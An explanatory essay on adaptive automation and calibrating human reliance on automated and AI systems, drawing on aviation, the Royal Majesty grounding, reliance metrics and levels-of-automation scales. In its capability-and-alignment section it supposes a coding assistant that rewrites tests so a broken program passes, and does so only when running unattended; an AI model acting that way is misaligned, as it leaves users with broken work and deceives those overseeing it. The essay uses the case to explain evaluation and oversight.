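# Adaptive Automation and Appropriate Reliance: How Trust in a System Should Vary with the Task and the User's Intent

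## Adaptive automation and the question of when to rely on a system

Adaptive automation is automation whose share of the work changes while people are using it, usually because the demands of the task have changed. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a study for the US Navy, gives the example of a pilot who controls some function of the aircraft by hand while the workload is moderate, then hands it to an automated subsystem while the workload peaks. The change in the pilot's situation is enough to change whether the pilot should rely on the subsystem, even if the subsystem itself has not improved.

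Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have asked since the 1970s how much a machine should do, when that should change, who should decide, and how far people should trust the result. Most of their evidence comes from aircraft, ships and industrial plants. The same questions arise for AI systems that behave as intended in some uses but not others.

### Automation, workload and awareness

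Automation here means a device or program that does, wholly or partly, something a person did or could do. Parasuraman and colleagues chose a very similar definition as a compromise between people who counted any new cockpit technology as automation and people who counted only expert systems (programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists). Because the definition includes machines that do only part of a task, automation is a matter of degree. At one end, a pilot controls a function continuously. At the other, a machine does everything out of the pilot's sight, including checking its own work. The level of automation is how much of a given function the machine performs, and several researchers have drawn up numbered scales for it.

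Workload is the mental demand of a task relative to what the person can give at that moment, so the same runway approach can overload one pilot and leave another with attention to spare. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in the system and its surroundings and what is likely to happen next. Automating a function to lower workload may also reduce situation awareness, since a pilot who no longer performs the function may lose track of it.

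Automation does not always reduce workload. Parasuraman and colleagues quote McDaniel's argument about fighter aircraft in which the automation of a critical function is not perfectly reliable. A pilot who watches the automation continuously can step in within about a second of a malfunction. A pilot who is busy with something else needs several seconds to notice the failure and work out what it is, and in many situations the aircraft would be lost in that time. The pilot therefore has to keep watching the automation, so it frees no attention for other tasks.

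### Why trust and reliance are separate

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of the research, defines trust as the attitude that a system will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system do something or acting on its output. Lee and See connect the two using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. People tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they distrust, but trust does not always lead to reliance. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

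In the Navy study, when a flight plan changed during the approach to landing, pilots had to reprogram the flight management system at one of the busiest moments of the flight. They usually turned it off and flew the approach manually. The trouble was the effort of setting it up, so counting only how often pilots used the system could wrongly suggest that they distrusted it.

Trust and reliance can differ for other reasons too. A London School of Economics blog describes a crew that appeared to accept and trust an AI agent but seldom used it, because the workers feared that further agents would make them redundant. People also sometimes rely on a system for reasons that have little to do with trust. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a review of Shoshana Zuboff's book on computerised workplaces, quotes a worker who reasoned that anyone who follows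 the computer's instructions passes the responsibility to the computer. Trust questionnaires and observations of what people do are therefore poor substitutes for each other.

Appropriate reliance means relying on a system where that serves the user's goal better than the alternatives, and not relying on it elsewhere. Over-reliance is relying on a system where one should not, and under-reliance is failing to rely on it where one should. The older literature calls these misuse and disuse, after Parasuraman and Riley (1997). *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), written for the US Army, glossed them as relying too much and using too little. "Over-reliance" and "under-reliance" are less likely to mislead now, because "misuse" suggests using a system to do harm, and the people in the older studies were mostly trying to do their jobs.

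### Over-reliance: the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the passenger ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot used position data from a GPS receiver and corrected for wind and current to keep the ship on a programmed track. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the navigator compared the GPS position with that from Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system, about half an hour after the scheduled departure, and the two agreed to within about a mile.

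About twenty minutes after that check, the GPS antenna cable separated. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from heading and speed alone. Nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect the switch, so it kept steering by the estimates and no longer corrected for wind or current. The ship drifted slowly west-southwest. Lee and See say the drift lasted 24 hours, but the NTSB's times imply about 33.

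The officers had several chances to notice that the ship was off course. On the second evening, a radar target appeared at about the time, bearing and distance at which the chief officer expected the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The chief officer took it for that buoy, though glare on the water prevented a visual check. It was probably a different buoy, marking a shoal about 17 miles west of the lanes. The second officer, who took the next watch, never saw the next buoy but told the master otherwise. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. At about 22:25 the ship ran onto a shoal some 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it to be. Nobody was killed or injured, but the damage and lost revenue came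 to about $7 million.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line lists the watch officers' "overreliance" on the automated bridge first in its statement of probable cause. It also lists the company's failure to train its officers, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. The investigators found that the officers knew the equipment's basic operation but lacked knowledge of its dead-reckoning mode. When the master checked the ship's progress from the bridge that evening, the displays showed it within 200 metres of its intended track.

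The officers' reliance on the autopilot was reasonable for the first 52 minutes. Then the cable parted and the equipment could no longer do what it had been doing, but the officers went on relying on it exactly as before. The error was the mismatch between their reliance and what the equipment could do, and several people besides the second officer contributed to it. It would therefore be too quick to attribute the case to lazy officers.

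### Under-reliance: the paper mills

Lee and See's example of the opposite error comes from Zuboff's field research, which included three paper mills. Pulp-mill operators had developed their skills through years of hands-on work and were used to checking the pulp directly. Computer control moved them away from the pulp and in front of a screen. Some of them rejected the automated controllers, which Lee and See believe undermined the automation's potential benefits.

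That judgement assumes the controller would have done better at the task the operator refused to give it, and an experienced operator may know of conditions in which it would not. The mills also produced over-reliance. The work became cleaner and safer, as The Christian Science Monitor reported from the book, but some workers now depended on a machine they did not trust, while others relied on it so completely that they could not recognise a problem on the floor unless it showed up on the screen. Telling all the workers to trust the system more, or all of them to trust it less, would have made matters worse for some of them.

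### From fixed lists to adaptive automation

Designers at first divided work between people and machines once, at the design stage. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) treats the list as the start of research on the subject and notes that researchers were still citing it sixty years later. A designer using such a list assigns each function to people or machines, whichever does it better.

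Parasuraman and colleagues observed that manufacturers tended to automate whatever the technology allowed. Bainbridge (1983) noted the paradox that even highly automated systems still need people to supervise, adjust and maintain them. But the kind of work left to people changed. Zuboff (1981), in *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work*, describes a bored and angry airline pilot whose only job now is to monitor the computer that makes the flight decisions. Many pilots of highly automated aircraft began flying by hand from time to time because they were afraid of losing the skill.

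In 1976, the engineer William Rouse proposed an alternative in which the division of work varies with the situation. He later wrote, in a passage quoted in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design* (Prinzel, 2003), that the amount of aid should rise when the demands of the task would otherwise push human performance below an acceptable level. Rouse recalled that pilots' comments in 1974–75 ranged "from thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule". By 1987 he found them "quite positive but still conservative".

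Strictly speaking, automation is adaptive when the system changes the level of automation and adaptable when the user does. The pilot who hands over a function at the peak is therefore using adaptable automation, although Parasuraman and colleagues used the case to illustrate adaptive automation.

Around 1990 the US Navy began funding experiments under a programme called Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits. (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, date the programme to 1980, but this looks like a misprint, since the Navy report that set out its basis is dated July 1990.) That report is the study by Parasuraman and colleagues, which the Navy issued in 1992. It described the original promise of adaptive automation, which was that it would keep workload neither too high nor too low. Pilots would also keep their manual skills by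 continuing to use them, and would stay involved in the flight instead of merely watching it.

The same report is frank about how little stood behind the promise. The approach, Parasuraman and colleagues wrote, had "yet to be demonstrated reliably, either in the laboratory, simulator, or cockpit". Design advice rested mostly on what they called "armchair" analysis and on experience with older systems. Even the harm that adaptive automation was supposed to cure had only patchy experimental support:

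- Wickens and Kessel had people watch for a sudden change in the behaviour of a system in a tracking task. Those who only monitored detected the change more slowly than those who were also steering.
- Fuld, Liu and Wickens ran a similar comparison with a task of assigning customers to queues, and found the reverse: people caught more errors when the computer appeared to be doing the assigning. The design may have helped them, because the "automated" run replayed their own earlier decisions.
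- Kibbe and Wilson tested how much people remembered from a simulated electronic-warfare display and found no significant difference between manual and automated operation.

The evidence has since improved. In the history by Hancock and colleagues, Parasuraman wrote that in experiments, adaptive automation had relieved, "at least partly", unbalanced workload, complacency and reduced situation awareness. This is a favourable but modest verdict from someone who helped found the field. Whether it is better for the system or the user to make changes was among the questions Parasuraman considered still open.

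### Capability and alignment

The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver failed because it could no longer do its job. An AI system can also fail by doing something else when it is able to do the job. Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its users and developers intend, and capability is how much the system is able to do.

Suppose a company asks a coding assistant to repair a program until all its tests pass. If the assistant cannot find the fault, the failure is one of capability. If it could have repaired the fault but instead rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes, the failure is one of alignment. The two may look alike because both leave the company with a broken program, but they call for different precautions. Giving the assistant only easy tasks is a sensible response to limited capability, but it may not stop the assistant from rewriting tests.

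Lee and See draw a related distinction in their work on trust in automation. They start from studies of trust between people, in which we trust others partly for their ability and partly for their benevolence, meaning that their motives are aligned with ours. For machines, they replaced benevolence with purpose, meaning whether people are using the automation within the range its designers intended. They had in mind devices whose purpose belongs to the designer, so applying the distinction to AI systems is an inference from their work. It suggests checking whether each use is within the system's intended range, since one use can be within it and the next outside it.

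Alignment can vary with how a system is used. For example, a coding assistant might repair programs properly while a programmer reads every change, but rewrite the tests when it runs unattended overnight. A single overall score would describe neither situation. Alignment can also depend on the user's intent. If a stranger asks for help breaking into a company's network, the developer intends the assistant to refuse, but the same refusal may serve nobody's intention when the company's own security team is asking in order to test its defences.

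Anyone who deploys or judges such a system has to decide how much reliance the task warrants, given how well people's trust matches what the system can do (calibration) and how finely that trust distinguishes between functions and occasions (specificity). They then have to choose a level of automation for each part of the task, the event or measurement that should change that level (the trigger), and whether the system or the user should make the change. People's reliance will shift as they work with the system, and someone has to notice and correct this. AI systems also need testing by task, user and level of autonomy to find the uses in which their behaviour departs from what people intended.

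## How much reliance a task warrants and how to measure it

Whether someone should rely on a system for a task depends on how well the system does the task, how well the person would do it themselves, and how serious a mistake would be. People rarely know any of these exactly. They decide largely by how much they trust the system, so it matters how closely that trust matches what the system can do.

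### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe several ways trust can match or fail to match a system. One is calibration, the match between trust and capability, which they draw as a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical. Trust equals capability on the diagonal. Above the diagonal is overtrust, which leads people to over-rely, and below it is distrust, which leads them to under-rely.

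Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose an office has five transcription programs whose accuracy ranges from 60% to 99%, and a clerk trusts each one as if it were about 80% accurate. The clerk's trust is roughly correct on average, but it doesn't help the clerk choose a program to transcribe a court hearing.

Functional specificity is how much trust differs between a system's functions and modes, and temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time and between situations. The Royal Majesty's officers showed neither kind of specificity, because their trust did not change when the antenna cable separated and they trusted the receiver's two modes, GPS and dead reckoning, equally, although dead reckoning was far less accurate over a long voyage.

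People who trust automation more are not necessarily worse at catching its failures. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures in one condition, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

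Specificity is hard to acquire because people learn only about the situations they meet. In *Trust in automated vehicles*, Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) point out that a driver's trust may be well calibrated in some situations and badly calibrated in others, particularly new ones. They would therefore measure experience by the number of different situations the driver has seen the car in rather than by distance, so a commuter who has driven the same stretch of motorway five hundred times would still count as inexperienced.

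### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three kinds. Performance is what the system does, including its past record and reliability. Process is how the system works, and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers made it, and whether people are using it within the range the designers intended.

A hospital deciding whether to trust a program that reads chest X-rays can consider its performance, process and purpose. Performance is how often the program has been right. Process might include whether it responds to the lungs or to a label in the corner of the image. Purpose is the use its designers intended, which is a problem if they built it for adults and a doctor wants to use it on a child.

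People use one kind of information about a system to infer another. A good record suggests a sound method, and knowing the designers' intent helps people guess how the system will perform. Trust tends to suffer when these inferences conflict with each other or with what people see. Trust based on only one kind of information can also be volatile. Lee and See draw on research on close relationships, which found that trust based on understanding someone's motives was less fragile than trust based only on their reliable behaviour.

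Purpose deserves more attention than the other two because the comparison between people and machines is weakest there. It corresponds to benevolence in trust between people, and judging benevolence partly means asking whether the other person has a motive to lie. For machines, Lee and See expected that operators who know the designers' intent would trust the automation to achieve the goals it was designed for.

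That works well when the designer and the user want the same thing, as they mostly do in a cockpit, but their aims can differ. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of financial advisers who steer clients towards the products that earn the adviser the biggest bonus. A bank could build a program to do the same. A customer who used it to choose a pension would be using it as its designers intended, but would be wrong to trust it. Schemmer and colleagues add that the designers of such a system would have little interest in helping customers tell good advice from bad.

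Someone judging purpose has to ask both whether the use is within the designers' intent and whether the designers intended what the user wants. Lee and See's definition covers only the designers' intent, though the link they make to benevolence suggests that they also had the user's interests in mind. Using a system outside its intended range is not always a mistake. The X-ray program might do well on children, but its record with adults is weak evidence of that, and the hospital would need a new record with children.

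### Relying on part of the work

An invented example shows how much specificity can matter. A system that sorts insurance claims is right 98% of the time on routine claims, which make up 80% of the work, and 58% of the time on unusual claims, which make up the other 20%. Overall, it is right in 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90% of cases. A claims officer working alone is right 85% of the time on either kind.

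If the officer has to treat all claims alike, relying on the system is better, because its accuracy is 90% and the officer's is 85%. But if the officer relies on the system for routine claims and decides the unusual ones personally, overall accuracy rises to 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 85% = 95.4%. An officer who trusted the system at 90% on every claim would be calibrated to its overall accuracy, but would trust it 8 points too little on routine claims and 32 points too much on unusual ones.

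Now suppose that a storm triples the number of claims, and the overloaded officer is right only half the time.

| | Officer right 85% of the time | Officer right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Never rely on the system | 85% | 50% |
| Rely on it for everything | 90% | 90% |
| Rely on it for routine claims only | 95.4% | 88.4% |

Relying on the system throughout is now the best policy. The system is no better at unusual claims than it was before the storm, but 58% is still better than 50%. Relying on it throughout would also be best without a storm if the officer was right about fewer than 58% of unusual claims.

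Busy people don't necessarily rely on systems to the right extent. In a laboratory experiment with 34 participants, *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance* found that people relied on AI appropriately for decisions with a low mental workload but tended to over-rely on it for those with a high one.

The 95.4% also depends on the officer recognising an unusual claim on sight. Taking over an unusual claim raises the chance of a correct decision by 27 percentage points, while taking over a routine one lowers it by 13. But there are four times as many routine claims, so an officer who took over every unusual claim and, out of caution, half of the routine ones would be right 90.2% of the time, barely better than leaving everything to the system.

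Judging case by case whether to rely on a system helps only when at least some of its errors are systematic. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people can learn, from random errors, which don't. If all the errors are random, the best policy is to always rely on a system that does better than the person on average, and never rely on one that does worse. They cite Wang and colleagues, who considered automation that is right 99% of the time and a person who is right 50% of the time, and concluded that always relying on the automation would be appropriate.

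### When an answer is worth checking

So far the officer either accepts the system's answer or does the work alone. Often it is possible to check the answer instead. A check costs time whether or not anything is wrong, and it saves the loss only if the answer is wrong and the check finds the error. It therefore makes sense to accept an answer unchecked when

chance of an error × chance that a check finds it × loss from the error < cost of checking.

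To continue the invented example, suppose that a check takes $3 of the officer's time and finds 75% of errors. For a routine claim, the chance of an error that the check would find is 2% × 75% = 1.5%. For an unusual one, it is 42% × 75% = 31.5%. What to do then depends on the loss:

| Loss from an error | Expected saving, routine claim | Expected saving, unusual claim | What to check, at $3 a check |
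|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.08 | $1.58 | Nothing |
| $100 | $1.50 | $31.50 | Unusual claims only |
| $1,000 | $15 | $315 | Everything |

The officer should check unusual claims when an error would cost more than about $9.50, and routine claims when an error would cost more than $200. Whether 98% accuracy is enough depends on how much the errors in the other 2% would cost.

People seem to make a rough version of this calculation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, reports that people are less likely to over-rely when a correct answer matters a lot. It contrasts avoiding an unprofessional email to one's boss with judging the sentiment of a tweet.

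*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an AI system's explanations help only where they let people verify its answer, and that most do not. Experiments have often used explanations that mark which parts of the input most influenced the system, but these rarely led to better decisions than the person or the AI would have made alone. Under the rule, an explanation gives a reason to change how much one checks only if it makes a check easier or more likely to find an error.

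The rule has some limits. If no check could find the errors, the left side is zero, and the rule favours accepting the answer however large the loss. Checking would indeed waste time, but it may be better not to use the system for that task. The rule also holds only if the officer can correct an error before it does harm and doesn't change answers that were right. Finally, it counts only a check's benefit to the answer being checked. A check that finds a new kind of error also helps with every later claim of that kind, so it is worth checking a few answers even when no single check would justify the time.

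### Different tasks, different success rates

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, shows why functional specificity matters. OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, succeeded at its researchers' work without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the figure was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. Both figures cover 1 August to 18 October. A researcher who trusted the agents equally on both tasks would be badly wrong about at least one of them.

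The headline of Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, is fair, but the article's description says that the agents fail 75% of the complex coding tasks. OpenAI estimated how often the agents would succeed without human intervention, so the other 75% may include tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in. An agent that needs one correction is still useful to someone who is there to give it.

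How much checking a task needs depends on whether anyone would notice a failure. If an agent writes serving code that crashes the first time somebody runs it, finding the failure takes almost no effort. If an agent misses a problem in a training run that nobody else is watching, the problem may continue for days. It could be sensible for researchers to let agents draft and test the code instead of writing it themselves, and to set a second alarm on the training runs instead of leaving the monitoring entirely to agents.

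The figures are also relevant to temporal specificity. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed without intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Anyone who still judged the agents by their performance in March was probably under-relying on them by the autumn. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they gave the agents to do, so the rise is not a pure measure of capability. Neither is the difference between monitoring and coding, since the researchers presumably delegated the tasks they thought suitable. Another company with the same agents could see quite different rates.

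### Why a questionnaire cannot show calibration

Calibration compares trust with capability. A questionnaire can measure trust, but the comparison also requires a record of how the system performed.

In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 people in South Korea, each of whom rated an AI system they had chosen. The survey measured "trust calibration" by asking people whether their trust matched the system's performance and whether they could judge when to trust it. People who trusted the system more also rated their calibration higher (standardised coefficient 0.63), and those who rated their calibration higher reported relying on the system more (0.60). People who trusted their systems far too much could have produced the same result, because they too would think their trust was well deserved. Rehman therefore calls the measure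 perceived calibration, and notes that testing actual calibration would require independent evidence of how the systems performed.

Self-reports are not a very good guide to reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared what participants said about relying on an AI system with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Better calibration does not necessarily change what people do. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

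Walker and colleagues argue instead that assessing the balance between trust and capability offers more insight into how, why and when people use automation than measuring it objectively. That may be true for someone who wants to understand drivers, but assessing the balance still requires knowing what the car can do. One of their examples of good calibration is a driver who gets ready to take the wheel because the car seems about to signal a handover. That driver is well calibrated only if the car has reached its limits.

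Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, designed an experiment to measure trust, reliance and capability on comparable scales. Participants sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt and can hand any share of the work to an automated helper called Otto. Otto sorts 20%, 50% or 80% of its pieces in time, depending on the round. After every twenty pieces, the game stops and participants report how much they trust Otto and themselves. The experimenters can then compare stated trust, the share of work handed over, and Otto's actual capability. They had not yet published results when they described the design.

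The setup looks well suited to measuring calibration and resolution, but it is less suited to measuring functional specificity because Otto is equally good at every kind of piece. The results are also easy to misread, because trust should match capability, while reliance should depend on how that capability compares with the alternative. If Otto's capability is 50%, giving it 50% of the work won't necessarily earn the most points. In the insurance example, the officer should hand over *all* of the routine claims, not 98% of them.

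### Counting when people switch

Researchers often measure reliance directly by having people answer a question, showing them the system's advice, and letting them answer again. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this sequence. Without the initial answer, a researcher can't tell whether someone whose final answer matches the system's advice was persuaded by it or already held that view.

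Schemmer and colleagues built two measures on this procedure, and they leave out every case where the person's initial answer and the system's advice agree. If all the answers are the same, nobody can tell whom the person relied on. That leaves the disagreements. For a question with a right answer, the interesting ones are those where either the person or the system was right. Here is an invented set of forty:

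| Who was right at first | What the person did | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the system | Switched to the system's answer | Correct AI reliance | 24 |
| Only the system | Kept their own answer | Under-reliance | 6 |
| Only the person | Kept their own answer | Correct self-reliance | 4 |
| Only the person | Switched to the system's answer | Over-reliance | 6 |

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the system's answer, out of those where only the system was right. Here it is 24 / 30 = 0.80. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where only the person was right. Here it is 4 / 10 = 0.40. A perfect score on each is 1. This person usually accepts good advice, but gave up a correct answer in 6 of the 10 cases where the system was wrong and disagreed.

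Reporting two numbers is better than reporting a single score because over-reliance and under-reliance have opposite remedies. However, the person made six mistakes in each direction, and their self-reliance score is so much lower only because fewer cases tested it. Ten cases are also too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95% confidence interval around 4 out of 10 runs from about 17% to 69%, so the person's self-reliance could be very poor or fairly good. This problem will be common with good systems because they leave few cases in which only the person is right.

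*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports several measures besides these two. One is the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which the person adopted the system's answer. Here it is 30 / 40 = 0.75, but someone who switched at random three times out of four would score the same. Another is accuracy when there was initial disagreement. The person ended up right in 24 + 4 = 28 of the 40 cases, or 70%, while always switching would have made them right in 30.

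### Comparing people with a rational decision-maker

Two ways of judging reliance can give opposite results for the same person. Low self-reliance suggests that someone relies on the system too much, but if they do better than they would have alone and worse than the system would have alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this contradiction in published experiments. They blame the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to accept the system's advice when it is correct and reject it when it is not, a rule nobody can follow without already knowing the answer.

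*In Search of Verifiability* draws a related distinction between outcome-graded reliance, judged by whether the advice turned out to be correct, and strategy-graded reliance, judged by whether the system could be expected to do better than the person. The claims officer who accepts all routine decisions is following the right strategy, even though 2% of them are wrong.

Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same information, knows the relevant probabilities, and picks either the person's answer or the system's. The comparison uses four average scores:

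- The baseline is the score from always following the system or always following the person's initial answers, whichever is better.
- The benchmark is the rational decision-maker's score when choosing case by case.
- The constrained benchmark is the rational decision-maker's score when forced to follow the system exactly as often as the real person did.
- The last is the score that the real person achieved.

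The benchmark minus the baseline is the most that combining the person with the system could gain. In the insurance example, this difference is 95.4% − 90% = 5.4 percentage points while the officer is fresh. It is zero once the officer is overloaded, so there is no point in asking the officer to choose.

The person's shortfall splits into two parts. Reliance loss, the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, comes from following the system too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss, the gap between the constrained benchmark and the person's actual score, comes from following the system in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the possible gain.

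In the forty disagreements above, always following the system gives the baseline of 30 correct decisions. If the information on the screen was enough to tell who was right each time, the benchmark is 40. Reaching it means following the system in 30 cases, which is how often the person did follow it, so the reliance loss is zero. With the person's 28 correct decisions, the discrimination loss is (40 − 28) / (40 − 30) = 1.2, so the person lost more than combining their judgment with the system's could have gained. Urging this person to trust the system more or less would not address the problem, which was choosing when to follow it.

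But suppose nothing on the screen showed whether the system was right. A rational decision-maker would then follow the system all 40 times and get 30 right. The person followed it in only 75% of cases, and so was under-relying. The same two ratios, 0.80 and 0.40, fit both accounts.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues gave people questions from a law-school admission test along with an AI's advice, in some conditions with explanations. The explanations did not improve performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than they should have, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following its advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI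 was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from their answers, which made the task a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.

The method's weak point is its benchmark. If every case is different, as with written reviews, people can't directly learn how often the system is right in similar cases. Guo and colleagues' main analysis in effect lets the rational decision-maker learn from each case's actual outcome, which sets the benchmark too high. They also grouped similar cases to get a lower estimate, and report that their conclusions held. Even so, a large discrimination loss may partly reflect information that no real participant could have used.

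### What the measures still miss

Newer experiments show why reliance should be measured separately for correct and incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

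Besides the two ratios, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) reported how often participants chose each of three diseases (a cold, influenza and dengue) before and after seeing the AI's advice. These counts can show whether advice pushes people towards one particular answer. Two people with the same ratios might have very different counts if one of them defers to the AI mainly on dengue.

Researchers have not settled on a standard way to measure appropriate reliance. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 16 reported plain accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 8 under-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance and 9 relative self-reliance. Twenty used novices or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their expertise. Raees and Papangelis also found little work on how reliance develops over time, so most of these scores do not measure temporal specificity.

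The ratios also give every mistake the same weight, so approving a fraudulent million-dollar claim counts the same as misfiling a small one. They don't measure effort either. A person who spent an hour checking every answer could score a perfect 1 on both ratios and have gained nothing by using the system. A decision-theoretic score can include the severity of mistakes and the effort of checking, but only if somebody assigns values to them.

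The method also doesn't work for some tasks. People usually give a coding agent a job to avoid doing it themselves, so they have no initial answer to switch from. Some questions also have no answer key. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer, and instead studies how people choose between AI advisers that agree with them about the decision, the values behind it, or both. Researchers can measure this kind of agreement, but someone who always picks the adviser that agrees with them is not necessarily relying on it appropriately.

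## Choosing a level of automation for each part of a task

The claims officer in the earlier example divided the work by type of claim. The officer could also divide the work within a single claim, letting the system gather the documents and estimate the damage but personally deciding what to pay. Whoever sets up such a system has to choose how much it does at each step and how much control the officer keeps.

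### Ten levels

The best-known scale for this comes from the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who published it in 1978 in a report on undersea machines that people operate from a distance. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave a revised version, which runs roughly as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
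|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
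| 9 | Acts, and determines for itself whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The middle levels matter most in practice. At level 4, the computer suggests an action and the person carries it out. At level 5, the computer carries it out if the person consents. At level 6, the computer acts unless the person objects in time. Levels 5 and 6 look alike while the person is paying attention, but if the person is away, nothing happens at level 5 and the action goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 up, the person can only react to what the computer has already done, and from level 8 up, they may never hear about it unless they ask.

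The scale describes who has authority, and people don't always use the authority they have. An engineer who approves every suggestion without reading it is formally working at level 5, but the result is much the same as at level 7.

### A separate level for each stage

The ten levels mostly describe decisions and actions, but a machine can also do the work that comes before a decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore distinguished four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A navigation app collects traffic reports, predicts the delay on each road and picks a route, but the driver still steers. With a self-parking car, the driver may find the space and decide to use it, and the car then steers into it. No single level describes either case well, because the level differs between stages.

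Their design procedure starts with these stages. The designer asks what a machine could do at each one and picks a provisional level. The designer then checks that level against four primary criteria, all of which concern the people who will work with the system:

- Workload: does the automation reduce it, or does supervising the automation add more work than it saves?
- Situation awareness: will people still know what is going on?
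- Complacency: will they stop checking the automation properly?
- Loss of skill: will they still be able to do the job if they have to?

If a level of automation does badly on these criteria, the designer changes it and checks again. The designer then considers secondary criteria, which include how reliable the automation is, how serious its errors would be, and how easily it fits in with other systems. These may lead the designer to start over.

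Reliability can come second because the primary criteria already depend on it. People have to watch unreliable automation, which adds to their workload, and they tend to stop watching automation that almost never fails. The procedure has no formula for weighing the criteria, so two competent designers could reasonably choose different levels.

### Example: two jobs for a coding agent

Suppose a company uses an AI coding agent for two jobs. In one, a test of an internal reporting tool has started to fail after a software update. In the other, the live payment system has charged some customers twice. The company might choose these levels (the numbers appear only for deciding and acting, which the ten-level scale fits best):

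| Stage | Routine test fix | Change to the live payment system |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: the agent reads whatever code and logs it needs | Fairly high: the agent reads code and logs, but an engineer chooses which customer records it sees |
| Analysing it | High: the agent diagnoses the fault alone | Medium: the agent proposes a diagnosis and the engineer reproduces the fault to confirm it |
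| Deciding | Level 7: the agent chooses a repair and reports its choice | Level 3: the agent offers a few repairs and the engineer chooses |
| Acting | Level 7: the agent edits a separate copy of the code, runs the tests and reports | Level 5: the agent releases the repair once the engineer approves |

Workload matters most for the test fix. If twenty such faults occur each week and an engineer needs ten minutes to approve each step of a repair, the approvals take more than three hours a week, and the engineer might as well do some of the repairs. Losing track of the reporting tool's details matters less, since engineers can look them up.

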